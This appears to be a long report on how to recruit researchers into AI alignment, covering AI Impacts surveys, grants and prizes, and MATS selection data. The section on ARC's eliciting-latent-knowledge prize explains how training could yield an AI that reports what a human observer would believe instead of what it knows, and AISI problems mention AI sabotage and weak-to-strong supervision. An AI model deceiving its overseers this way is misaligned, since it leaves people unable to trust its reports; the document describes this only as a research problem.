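The share of researchers who put the risk above a given level is more useful to a recruiter. AI Impacts randomly gave each participant one of three versions of the question. Across all three, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. In 2023, AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of participants put it at 10% or more, depending on the question.

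In 2023, 68% of survey participants thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About a third of all participants were therefore optimists who saw a serious risk. A recruiter who assumes that only pessimists will listen would overlook them.

AI Impacts also asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. The share of respondents who said more or much more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT. An earlier survey of 524 machine-learning authors by Baobao Zhang and colleagues also found that a strong majority favoured giving safety research higher priority.

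Over the same period, researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner. In 2022, they estimated that machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. By the end of 2024, their estimate was 2042. Support for safety research barely changed, which suggests that most of the people who could be persuaded by shorter timelines already supported it.

If 51% of researchers who publish at these venues see at least a 10% risk and 72% want more safety research, then between 23% and 51% hold both views. These researchers seem to accept that the danger is real and that society is doing too little about it.

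### How firm the numbers are

People who take AI risk seriously may be more likely to answer a survey about it. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) raised this objection to the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. The rate fell to about 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

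AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method well on several points. The invitations obscured the topic, so unconcerned researchers had no special reason to ignore them. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders. In 2023, it looked up details of people who hadn't responded and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. But researchers with the same job, country and experience can still differ in how much they worry about AI, and comparing demographics can't detect that difference.

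A recruiter can avoid much of the nonresponse problem by counting people instead of using percentages. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of the three extinction questions in 2024, about 760 gave a probability of at least 10%. That count would not shrink even if every researcher who didn't respond thought the risk was lower, and it exceeds the roughly 600 full-time technical safety staff that McAleese estimated for 2025. Some of the 760 probably work on safety already, but clearly more researchers believe in the danger than work in the field.

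It is less clear how firmly researchers hold these beliefs. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better than humans, and others when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The answers should be similar, but in 2024 they were 2042 and 2098. Since the wording changed the answer by 56 years, many respondents were probably making up an estimate on the spot. The answers about extinction were more consistent across wordings, but they were still guesses. Someone who picks 10% from a range of plausible numbers may not give the risk much more thought, let alone change jobs because of it.

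Press coverage made the estimates sound firmer than they were. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But 5% was the median answer among researchers who disagreed widely, and the question covered humanity's permanent loss of power as well as its extinction. If a recruiter tells researchers that "the field" believes in a 5% or 10% risk, the half of the audience with lower estimates may dispute the claim.

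The sample also probably underrepresents staff at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. These staff may think differently from academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Recruiters whose arguments depend on AI systems rapidly improving themselves will probably find it harder to persuade academics than company staff.

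All of these answers also predate the incidents of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers in the first nine days of October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and only 8% said it was not at all plausible. Nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. With 103 people, chance alone could move any of these figures by nine or ten percentage points, so the poll can't show whether the incidents changed researchers' minds.

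### What researchers worry about most

Researchers can think extinction is a real possibility and still worry more about other things. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 70% said the same about dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools, but only 46% did about a powerful AI system with badly set goals, the scenario closest to the alignment problem.

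A University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 is even less encouraging for the duty framing. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. Misinformation was again the most common concern, at 77%, followed by the use of personal data without consent and by cybercrime. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk when they could state their main concern in their own words.

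The 3% and the 51% are compatible, because a person can put a 10% chance on catastrophe when asked for a number and never mention it when asked what worries them. For recruiting, the 51% is closer to the share who wouldn't dismiss an appeal to duty, and the 3% is closer to the share who already have the danger on their minds. Applied to the 19,874 addresses that AI Impacts wrote to, 51% would be about 10,000 people and 3% about 600.

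The London survey is the weaker of the two in some respects. Only 4% of those invited responded, which is low by any standard. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey and so has an interest in the comparison, also complains that the choice of whom to invite was not transparent and that the analysis seems to have left out a fifth of completed surveys.

About half of the researchers in the London survey agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, and those who did were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. This is only a correlation, and enthusiasm about AI could easily cause both beliefs. Still, the result should worry recruiters who begin by arguing that very capable AI is coming, because convincing someone of that may make them keener to build it. Recruiters also have to argue separately that such AI is dangerous.

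Views also differ between groups of researchers. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a breakdown of AI Impacts' 2022 data, suggests that researchers were more sympathetic to alignment research if they had up to five years' experience, had studied in North America, or had thought a lot about human-level AI. It also reports that academics were more concerned than industry researchers about existential risk in general, but less concerned about people being unable to control AI. Perhaps academics worry more about misuse. The difference could also be noise, because AI Impacts put different questions to different people and some of the groups were small.

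The result about experience agrees with Hobbhahn's impression that senior academics dismissed the problem more quickly. The result about prior thought is harder to use because worry could have led people to think about the problem, just as it could have led to familiarity in Field's survey.

### Agreeing that somebody should do it

More than 70% of researchers want society to prioritise safety research, yet few work in the field. Part of this gap comes from the wording of the survey question. It is about what society should do, so a respondent can say "much more" without committing to do any of it. It also covers any research that aims to reduce risks from AI, so a researcher who worries about deepfakes can want more safety research and have no interest in alignment. Support for safety research can also be far more common than awareness of alignment. In Gates's interviews in early 2022, only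 39% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment.

AI Impacts' questions about alignment itself come closer to the decision a recruit faces. Respondents read a short account of the problem by Stuart Russell, then said how important it was, how hard it was, and how valuable it was to work on today compared with other problems in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, 41% called it a very important problem, and others put it among the most important in the field. More than half thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now.

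These answers are reasonable together, because an important problem can still be a poor use of someone's time if nobody knows how to make progress on it, or if progress will be easier once the relevant systems exist. Appealing to duty repeats what these researchers already believe, that alignment matters, and presenting alignment as a hard puzzle may confirm their reason for staying away. They need to hear about a promising approach, which is close to what Gates's interviewees asked for.

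Even someone who thinks the work is valuable has no obligation to do it personally. Suppose that one researcher in a hundred works on safety and everybody agrees that the number should triple. Two more have to move, and the other ninety-seven can stay where they are without being inconsistent. A recruiter therefore can't infer from the 72% how many people feel any pull to switch. A recruiter who appeals to duty has to explain why this particular reader should be one of the two, for example because they have a rare skill or an unusually flexible job.

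In early 2021, AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety about what would help them. Academics were much more likely than people in industry to want reading lists, overviews and project ideas. People in industry were much more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and credentials that would impress employers. These answers fit a simple division in which alignment is presented to academics as a research problem and to people in industry as a career, but only 31 academics answered the question.

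The sample is also unusual. One of the people who ran the survey estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety. They also recalled that many respondents, perhaps anywhere from 20% to 70%, wanted some kind of help that already existed. If even the low end of that range is right, a good part of the gap between interest and action existed because people didn't know where to look for help, and had nothing to do with framing.

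### What people in the field say brought them in

Few surveys cover why alignment researchers joined the field, although asking them seems like the most direct way to find out which framing works. The surveys that come closest are mostly about other topics.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, surveyed people doing longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future. It asked which organisations, people and writings had influenced them. Answers like these help a funder decide which groups to support, but they don't necessarily show why people joined, because a single source can present alignment as a research problem, a moral duty and a career. Someone who credits 80,000 Hours may have gone to its website for the moral argument, the list of research problems or the job board.

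Another survey asked 70 people about their attitudes to arguments for AI risk. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of research events, described the survey as basically asking "what converted you" and offered to share the results privately. A recruiter could learn from the results only which arguments people found persuasive, not why they joined, since someone who joined for a well-paid fellowship and accepted the arguments later could still say which one they found most persuasive.

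The consulting company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) present the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. A forum version, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports that respondents did not think the field was on track to solve alignment or that current research covered the plausible approaches well.

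People evidently stay in alignment without believing that the field as a whole is succeeding, though this may not explain why they join. Some may feel that poor odds make their own contribution more urgent, while others may enjoy the work or need the job. Recruiters can at least conclude that keeping researchers doesn't require promising them success, and that a newcomer who was promised it will soon meet colleagues who disagree.

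### Who is missing from the answers

Any survey of people in the field includes only those who joined and stayed, so it can't measure how many people a framing repelled. Better questions would improve these surveys, but they would not remove this survivorship bias.

Suppose recruiters show an appeal to duty to 1,000 researchers. Twenty join, and 200 are so put off that they want nothing more to do with the field. The recruiters show the puzzle framing to another 1,000, of whom ten join and ten are put off. In a survey of the thirty recruits, two-thirds would say they came because of duty, and recruiters would probably conclude that they should use it more. Now suppose that one in ten of the people who were put off would otherwise have joined later. The field gained twenty people and lost twenty through the duty framing, while it gained ten and lost one through the puzzle framing.

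These numbers are invented, but Kaufman's conversation with the researcher who dismissed Yudkowsky's page suggests that such people exist. They don't appear in surveys of alignment researchers, and nobody knows how many there are.

Survivorship can also distort the result in the other direction. In the earlier worked example, the two framings recruited equally many people, but those recruited by the puzzle framing made up 62% of those who stayed. Someone surveying only those who stayed might conclude that the puzzle framing had recruited more people, when in fact it had retained more of them.

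The answers also depend on which appeals people heard. If recruiters appealed to duty with 5,000 researchers and presented alignment as a research puzzle to another 1,000, and 1% of each group joined, fifty of the sixty recruits would name duty even though the two appeals were equally effective. Well-paid fellowships were scarce for most of the field's history, so few people could have joined because of one. The answers of people who joined early therefore partly reflect what was on offer at the time.

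People who choose to attend an event can hold very different views from the wider profession. Kestin and Soares asked people at their Harvard event nearly the same extinction question that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The groups differed in many ways, and the surveys were two years apart, but a gap that large shows that recruiters could badly misjudge people who don't attend such events by assuming they think like those who do.

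### How people remember their reasons

The other bias comes from memory. Someone who joined five years ago has since read the arguments many times, made friends who believe them and explained the job to relatives. When surveyed about why they joined, they may give the reason that best fits their life now, as Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model would predict.

Researchers will probably overreport the reasons their community respects. In a group that admires moral seriousness, "I wanted to prevent a catastrophe" sounds better than "I needed a postdoc". In a university department, "the problems are interesting" may sound more professional than either. The AE Studio respondents were good at predicting their community's views on which research directions were promising. If they understand its views on motives equally well, they know which answer would please their colleagues, and they may have come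 to believe that it is their real reason.

In the Zambian experiment, the career recruits valued career prospects somewhat more than the service recruits did on arrival, but nearly two years later the difference had almost disappeared. Anyone who first surveyed them then would have concluded that the two posters had attracted people with much the same interest in a career. The recruits were asked about the benefits of the job, not why they had applied, but people probably revise their reasons for applying at least as easily.

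The best time to ask researchers about their motives is before they join, and the answers should go to someone who has no say in whether they get in. Applicants to a safety fellowship have a strong incentive to claim the motives they think the selectors want. An independent researcher could ask them privately, then ask again after a year or two and count how many give different reasons.

AI Impacts is well placed to study the people who never apply, because it already writes to thousands of authors with no particular connection to alignment and randomly assigns different question wordings. It could ask whether they would spend a month on an alignment project, and vary whether the question mentions an interesting problem, a serious danger or a funded position. A few years later, it could check whether those who said yes had published anything on alignment.

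## Grants, prizes and problem lists aimed at outside researchers

The researchers who talked to Gates and Hobbhahn wanted a specific problem close to their own work. Since 2022, several organisations have published such problems and offered money for work on them. The organisers usually report how many people applied, but seldom how many were new to alignment or how long applicants stayed in the field.

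### A prize for eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes in January and February 2022 for ideas about "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means getting an AI to tell people what it knows.

ARC wanted a training method that reliably produces an AI that reports what it knows, even when people can't check its answers. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A thief takes it and props a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, while the people see nothing wrong. They could train the AI to answer questions by rewarding answers they judge correct. An AI that reports what it knows would then get full marks whenever people can check the answer, but so would an AI that says what a person watching the video would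 believe. The two give different answers only when the camera misleads people, and in those cases nobody knows which answer to reward.

ARC's contest presented alignment almost purely as a puzzle. Entrants didn't need a laboratory or an opinion about extinction. They described a training method, and ARC looked for a counterexample, an imaginable situation in which an AI trained that way would still mislead people.

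ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight of the first 25 entrants shared $70,000.

The prizes rewarded promising attempts, and the problem remained unsolved. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. He estimated he had spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals, and said he had not found a solution that excited him as real progress on alignment. A capable person could evidently reach the prize standard in a few days, so winning a prize is decent evidence of aptitude but weak evidence of useful research.

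The totals also don't separate newcomers from alignment researchers who entered in their spare time. Entering took some evenings but didn't require anyone to leave a job or supervisor. The contest was therefore a better test of whether a puzzle could interest people than of whether it could make them switch to alignment.

The AI Alignment Prize, an older contest that rewarded alignment work in general, ran from 2017 to 2019. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, which suggests that interest in such contests can fade. Its organisers thought that a lack of prestige had held it back. ARC received about twice as many proposals as all four rounds combined, perhaps because it set one specific problem, but the field had also grown by then.

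### OpenAI's grants for newcomers

In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Academic groups, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, split equally between a stipend and computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it especially wanted to bring new people into the field.

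OpenAI's announcement starts with superintelligence, which the company thought could arrive within ten years and might pose large risks. It soon turns to a technical example, in which a superhuman model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code and people can't reliably tell whether it is safe to run. OpenAI then promised "lots of low-hanging fruit", and on the page with the application details it called alignment a "solvable machine learning problem".

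That optimism addresses the right concern, because AI Impacts' 2023 survey suggests that researchers doubt they could make progress on alignment more than they doubt its importance. Judging by AE Studio's 2024 survey, though, many people in the field would not have made so strong a claim.

The University of Oxford put the grants' acceptance rate below 2% in *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). If the average grant was $200,000, the money would have covered fifty grants, which implies more than 2,500 applications. OpenAI's name probably attracted some of the applicants, though a commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* pointed out that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

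The lead applicant for the Oxford award was Philip Torr, who holds a research chair in computer vision and machine learning. The grant pays for a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, whose plans for interpretability research formed the core of the proposal. Torr's group already had a safety programme, so the grant did more to expand existing work than to recruit an outsider. If other awards followed the same pattern, a call that appears to target professors mainly recruits their students, who have less to give up.

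### Problems in each field's own language

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invites people who are "just beginning to explore" alignment, and says that solving it will take researchers who may never have considered it before. The government also gave an economic reason, claiming in a statement quoted in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to using AI.

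UK AISI put most effort into its problem lists. Its *Our priority research areas* sorts the questions by academic discipline and advises readers to go straight to their own. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explained why in an October 2025 keynote, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving argued that well-posed problems motivate scientists, and that alignment can frustrate them because its core concepts are still fuzzy. He wanted recruiters to state problems in the language of each discipline and to admit what each formal version leaves out.

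For example, one question in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lets an economist see straight away what is already known, which assumption fails for AI and what would count as an answer. Economists have long asked how an employer should pay an agent without knowing everything the agent might do. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll showed that a linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of the output, is best under certain assumptions. One is that the agent can't do anything that would severely harm the employer, such as sabotage, but nobody can assume that about a very capable AI. AISI therefore asks which arrangement is best when making the system less dangerous also makes it less useful.

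UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* does something similar for people who study how much computation different problems require. The question for them is under what conditions people or weaker AI systems can successfully supervise stronger ones.

AISI also looked for these people in their own communities. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) invited users of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, to a meeting in London and said he wanted people who had never worked on safety. When someone asked, "Curious. Why complexity theory?", he replied with a link to the problem list. AISI also quoted supporters such as Shafi Goldwasser, a prominent theoretical computer scientist at Berkeley, to show that the work was respectable.

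UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then new partners had raised total funding to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project.

A large number of grant applications is weaker evidence of new interest than it looks, because academics apply for grants as a normal part of their job. In 2015, when the field was tiny, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, offered grants for research on keeping AI beneficial. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that it received about 300 applications, requesting roughly $100 million in total.

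AISI's announcement doesn't give the number of newcomers either. Of the three projects it describes in detail, one belongs to LawZero, a safety non-profit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, so it isn't really an outsider. The second is led by two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will study rules and incentives for AI systems. AISI's list for economists cites papers they wrote together, so the list may have attracted them by showing how their own theories applied. They could also have been in touch with AISI before the list came out.

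The third project is by Eva Silverstein, a string theorist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli. Ganguli had already received money from an Open Philanthropy call that gave $15.7 million for alignment-related work on deep learning. This is one of the few signs that a researcher drawn in by a grant stayed interested, though it also means he wasn't new to alignment in 2026.

Their project builds on a training method that Silverstein had helped develop, and tests whether it makes the results of AI training easier to predict. Many physicists and machine-learning researchers would want to know this even if they didn't care about alignment. The team will also examine whether predictability helps developers steer models towards safer behaviour, which makes the project alignment research rather than other research under a new label. AISI tried to keep proposals relevant by having an expert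 work with each shortlisted applicant for about four weeks. A panel that excluded those experts then assessed the proposals. Applicants had to submit only short statements at the first stage, but they had just six weeks to prepare them, which favoured people who already knew the subject.

It is too early to know who will stay. AISI planned to reopen applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later called a similar programme that year unlikely and promised other academic grants. Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team have founded a non-profit with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies mathematics to alignment. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* introduces the founders, including Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post to work on alignment. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the non-profit offers theorists salaries well above academic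 norms. The organisation may give mathematicians who enjoy a first alignment project somewhere to continue, which a one-off grant doesn't.

### What it takes to move a scientist

Research on other sciences gives some idea of how far money can change what people study. Myers (2019), in *Scientist-led or mission-oriented*, examined calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers isolated the effect of winning by comparing scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the requested topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

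Myers then estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. A scientist deciding whether to enter a competition weighs the possible grant against the trouble of changing topic, so Myers compared the sums on offer, the similarity between each call and the scientist's earlier papers, and who applied. A 30% change required about $4 million in expected funding, more than the NIH gives under any of its common grants. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, in which even a "qualitatively small" change required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

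The average Alignment Project grant is worth roughly $600,000, less than a sixth of $4 million, and fewer than one applicant in thirteen received one. Over 800 applied anyway, perhaps partly because a theorist costs less to recruit to a new field than a biologist with a laboratory full of staff and equipment. The problem lists probably also helped by bringing the problems closer to applicants' existing work. The American Economic Association says Myers found scientists much more responsive to calls close to their current work. If that holds for economists and mathematicians, a funder could save a great deal of money by rewriting problems in the terms those fields use.

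The small change of topic also limits what the calls achieve. An economist who works on a new kind of contract for a year can easily change back. Myers's figure of four to five years is a reason not to expect a single grant to produce a permanent alignment researcher.

More encouragingly, the published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of moving them. This agrees with the Zambian experiment, where the career posters attracted stronger applicants. It weakens the fear that money mainly attracts people who can't get funding elsewhere, though productive scientists can still produce work that doesn't help.

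Changing field also puts researchers at a disadvantage that a grant doesn't remove. Nature Asia reports that Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents for *The pivot penalty in research* (2025). They found that the further scientists moved from their previous topics, the fewer citations their new work received, the harder it was to publish, and the less likely it was to be among the 5% most cited.

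Researchers who switch to a distant topic may differ from those who don't, for instance because their old research was going badly. The COVID-19 pandemic helps with this problem because it gave many scientists a reason to change topic that was unrelated to how their research was going. Papers on COVID-19 generally did well because demand for information was high, but their impact still fell sharply the further the topic was from the author's earlier work. Alignment research could follow the same pattern if demand for it keeps rising.

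The finding complicates Irving's case for outsiders. He argued that alignment may need only a few new ideas, as public-key cryptography did, and that people from other disciplines may find them because so few have looked. His case could survive a low average if a few outsiders succeeded spectacularly, but large moves also made highly cited papers less likely. Irving can reply that citations are a poor measure of a transformative idea, and that his translated problems let people contribute without moving far. A recruiter who presents alignment as a good career should still mention the penalty to anyone planning a large move.

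Prizes may bring in more people than you would expect from their cash value. Jin, Ma and Uzzi's *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (2021) covered more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines and compared those associated with a prize with similar ones that had none. Over the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers, attracted 37% more new entrants and kept 55% more of their scientists. Differences in research funding didn't explain the growth.

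Matching can't rule out that prize committees choose topics that are about to take off anyway. Most of these prizes also honour finished work, whereas ARC paid for short proposals. The comparison is therefore better evidence for a prestigious award for the best recent alignment research than for another contest like ARC's. Such an award would show young scientists that their discipline respects the work, and PhD students often told Hobbhahn they worried that it didn't.

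### The dispute over acclaimed outsiders

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that funders can't pay "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. Legible geniuses are people whose achievements others can easily recognise. The sum is close to Myers's estimate for a 30% change of direction. None of the three calls paid anything like it, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's claim with that much money.

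One of his reasons was that these people had proved themselves in fields where they quickly learn whether a result is good, and might do worse without that feedback. The penalty for changing field is consistent with this, although Hill and colleagues didn't study feedback. The argument fits a machine-learning engineer who sees a test score the same day better than it fits a theorist, who may work for years before knowing whether an idea leads anywhere. Mathematicians do find out whether a proof is correct, but checking a proof about supervising AI won't reveal whether real systems violate its assumptions.

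Yudkowsky also suspected their motives, because they had chosen fields where their talent would be visible, which may not be where humanity most needed it. He had little hope for anyone who had to hear the case for alignment from somebody else. One critic replied that nobody expects climate scientists to have discovered climate change for themselves. The critic has a point, since people can't neglect a problem they don't know about, and most of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 had never heard of AI alignment. Yudkowsky wrote that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress. He evidently thought their talent would transfer if they chose the problem early and for themselves.

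Another of Yudkowsky's premises was that great alignment work requires a rare ability that most geniuses lack. He admitted that he couldn't explain or teach this ability, so it is hard to test for. Its rarity counts against funding outsiders only if they are less likely to have it than the people who would otherwise get the money. Yudkowsky conceded that very talented people have better odds than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested in the subject and well read on it. That is an argument for OpenAI's student fellowships and for grants like Oxford's.

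Yudkowsky's doubts about judging the work are harder to answer. He thought that neither newcomers nor funders can tell good alignment research from bad, and that a billion dollars would mostly produce noise. ARC's counterexamples partly solved this problem, because anyone could follow the reasoning that defeated a proposal, but they couldn't show that a proposal was good. AISI relied on expert reviewers, whose judgement Yudkowsky would probably also distrust. If only his own verdict counts, no result can prove him wrong. In a fairer test, researchers who disagree about alignment would decide together in advance what counts as progress, then assess the sixty funded projects without knowing which came from newcomers.

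Yudkowsky preferred promising to pay large sums for good work once it was done. Funders would then not have to predict who would succeed, and the evidence on prizes suggests that this could attract people. But somebody would still have to recognise the good work, and researchers need an income while they do it, so the arrangement would suit tenured professors better than the young people he thought most promising.

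Even if he is right that most acclaimed outsiders will fail, funding them could be worthwhile at a lower price. Suppose one in fifty does excellent alignment research. Each success would cost $250 million at $5 million per researcher, but £22.5 million at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000. Nobody knows whether the true rate is one in fifty or one in five thousand. The first reports from the funded projects won't show which, because Myers's winners also stayed close to the topic while the effect of the money lasted.

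## Training programmes: who applies, who is chosen, who stays

Funders rarely publish what happened to their grant applicants. Training programmes have better records, and MATS, the fellowship that Dhan advertised to academics, has the fullest. Its summer 2026 advertisement on the Effective Altruism Forum opened with the same promise of a career.

For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, up from $15,000, and $24,000 for computing, up from $12,000. MATS could compare applicants from the two rounds to learn a little about whether better pay attracts different people, although other things also changed between the rounds.

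MATS's appeal changes during the application process. Applicants who pass the early stages choose among mentors, who mostly describe research problems. In MATS's *Summer 2026* listing, for example, the Alignment Research Center looks for people with a strong mathematical background who would be excited by its approach to explaining how neural networks behave. A fellow who responded to the career framing in January may therefore have been drawn by a research problem in March.

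### Who gets in

In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS for about 120 places, and 126 got offers. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers. A language model's initial screen removed about a tenth of the applicants. Scores for research skill, technical ability and soft skills then reduced the remaining 1,991 to 804, who applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them as people they would like to work with, and 63 of those were put on a waiting list.

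These figures come from 31 short analyses that MATS (2026) seems to have produced for its own use. The analyses name no author, but they use MATS's application data and its mentors' private ratings, and they recommend changes to the next round. They also mention that "Sanyu" re-ran some of the data, and a staff profile, MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, describes him as running the application process. A remark that one problem was "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI system did some of the work. The text and the tables sometimes disagree, so the simple counts are more trustworthy than the conclusions.

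MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* finds that mentors barely favoured applicants who had already been involved in AI safety. In a randomly chosen pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one would have listed more kinds of previous involvement 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Years of involvement predicted ranking slightly better, at 59.7%, but only 1,235 people gave a usable answer.

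MATS suggests that the count is a poor measure of commitment, because it doesn't distinguish someone who did one serious project from someone who attended several short courses. Mentors may also care more about whether a fellow can do the research. Either way, recruiters who want strong applicants for a fellowship like this have little reason to advertise only within the safety community. The result doesn't show whether newcomers stay as long as the others, because mentors rank applicants before the work starts.

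Connections seem to help applicants more than relevant courses do. Applicants with a reference from an AI safety organisation were more likely to be ranked, apparently by about 12 percentage points. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that 15.2% of people who had applied before were ranked, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Reapplying could be a sign of commitment, but people who reapply have also had another year to improve. Much of their advantage disappeared among those who reached the last stage.

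The earlier experiment in Zambia suggested that a selective programme can safely advertise career benefits if its selectors can recognise ability. MATS's selectors can do so only roughly. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that, across three earlier cohorts, all the measured application features together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with the fellows' ratings.

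MATS has ratings only for people it accepted, most of whom did well on the tests, so the tests may have kept out many people who would have struggled. But they are a poor guide to which of two good applicants will turn out better.

### What the applications reveal about motives

MATS has thousands of statements from applicants explaining why they want to join, but nobody seems to have sorted these by motive and compared the results with what the applicants went on to do. The nearest thing to such a comparison uses a question that asks applicants to rank several risks from AI. MATS scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches a reference ranking. Mentors ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1% of those in the highest-scoring fifth.

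This relationship is much clearer than the one for previous involvement, but the score measures agreement with MATS about risks. Someone who finds alignment fascinating but has no strong feelings about the danger could know the expected order, as could someone who mainly wants a job. Someone deeply worried about AI who disagrees with MATS about which risks matter most would score badly. The relationship may also be partly circular if MATS used the answers to decide which applicants mentors would see.

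Applicants also explained their top three risks in writing. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that detection software flagged 22% of 1,977 of these explanations as AI-generated, even though MATS doesn't allow applicants to use language models unless a form permits it. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the people with flagged explanations and 9.7% of those whose text appeared to be their own. Such software makes mistakes, especially with people who use AI to polish their English. Still, a researcher who wanted to study motives from these texts would first have to consider whether the applicants wrote them.

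In two earlier cohorts, human reviewers scored each applicant's "AI safety motivation". Together with scores for research independence, publications and technical skill, this score explained 16% of the variation in mentors' ratings in one cohort and 18% in the other, according to MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*. The analysis doesn't separate the effect of motivation from that of the other three scores, and one of the cohorts had only 59 people with complete data.

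Mentors' ratings are not a reliable way to tell whether committed fellows do better research. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that the four ratings mostly rise and fall together. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's research probably also assumes that the fellow cares about the mission, so comparing the ratings could make motivated people look like better researchers even if they aren't.

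Chris Ackerman has argued in a memo that MATS should filter graduating fellows more strictly for their commitment to AI safety. But once applicants hear that a certain ranking of risks scores well, ambitious people will learn it, and the score will measure how well they prepared. A record of sacrifices, such as turning down a better-paid job, is harder to fake, but it favours people who could afford to make them.

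### How many stay

MATS has made several claims about its alumni:

| Source | Whom it covers | Share in safety work | Share of everyone if nobody else stayed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
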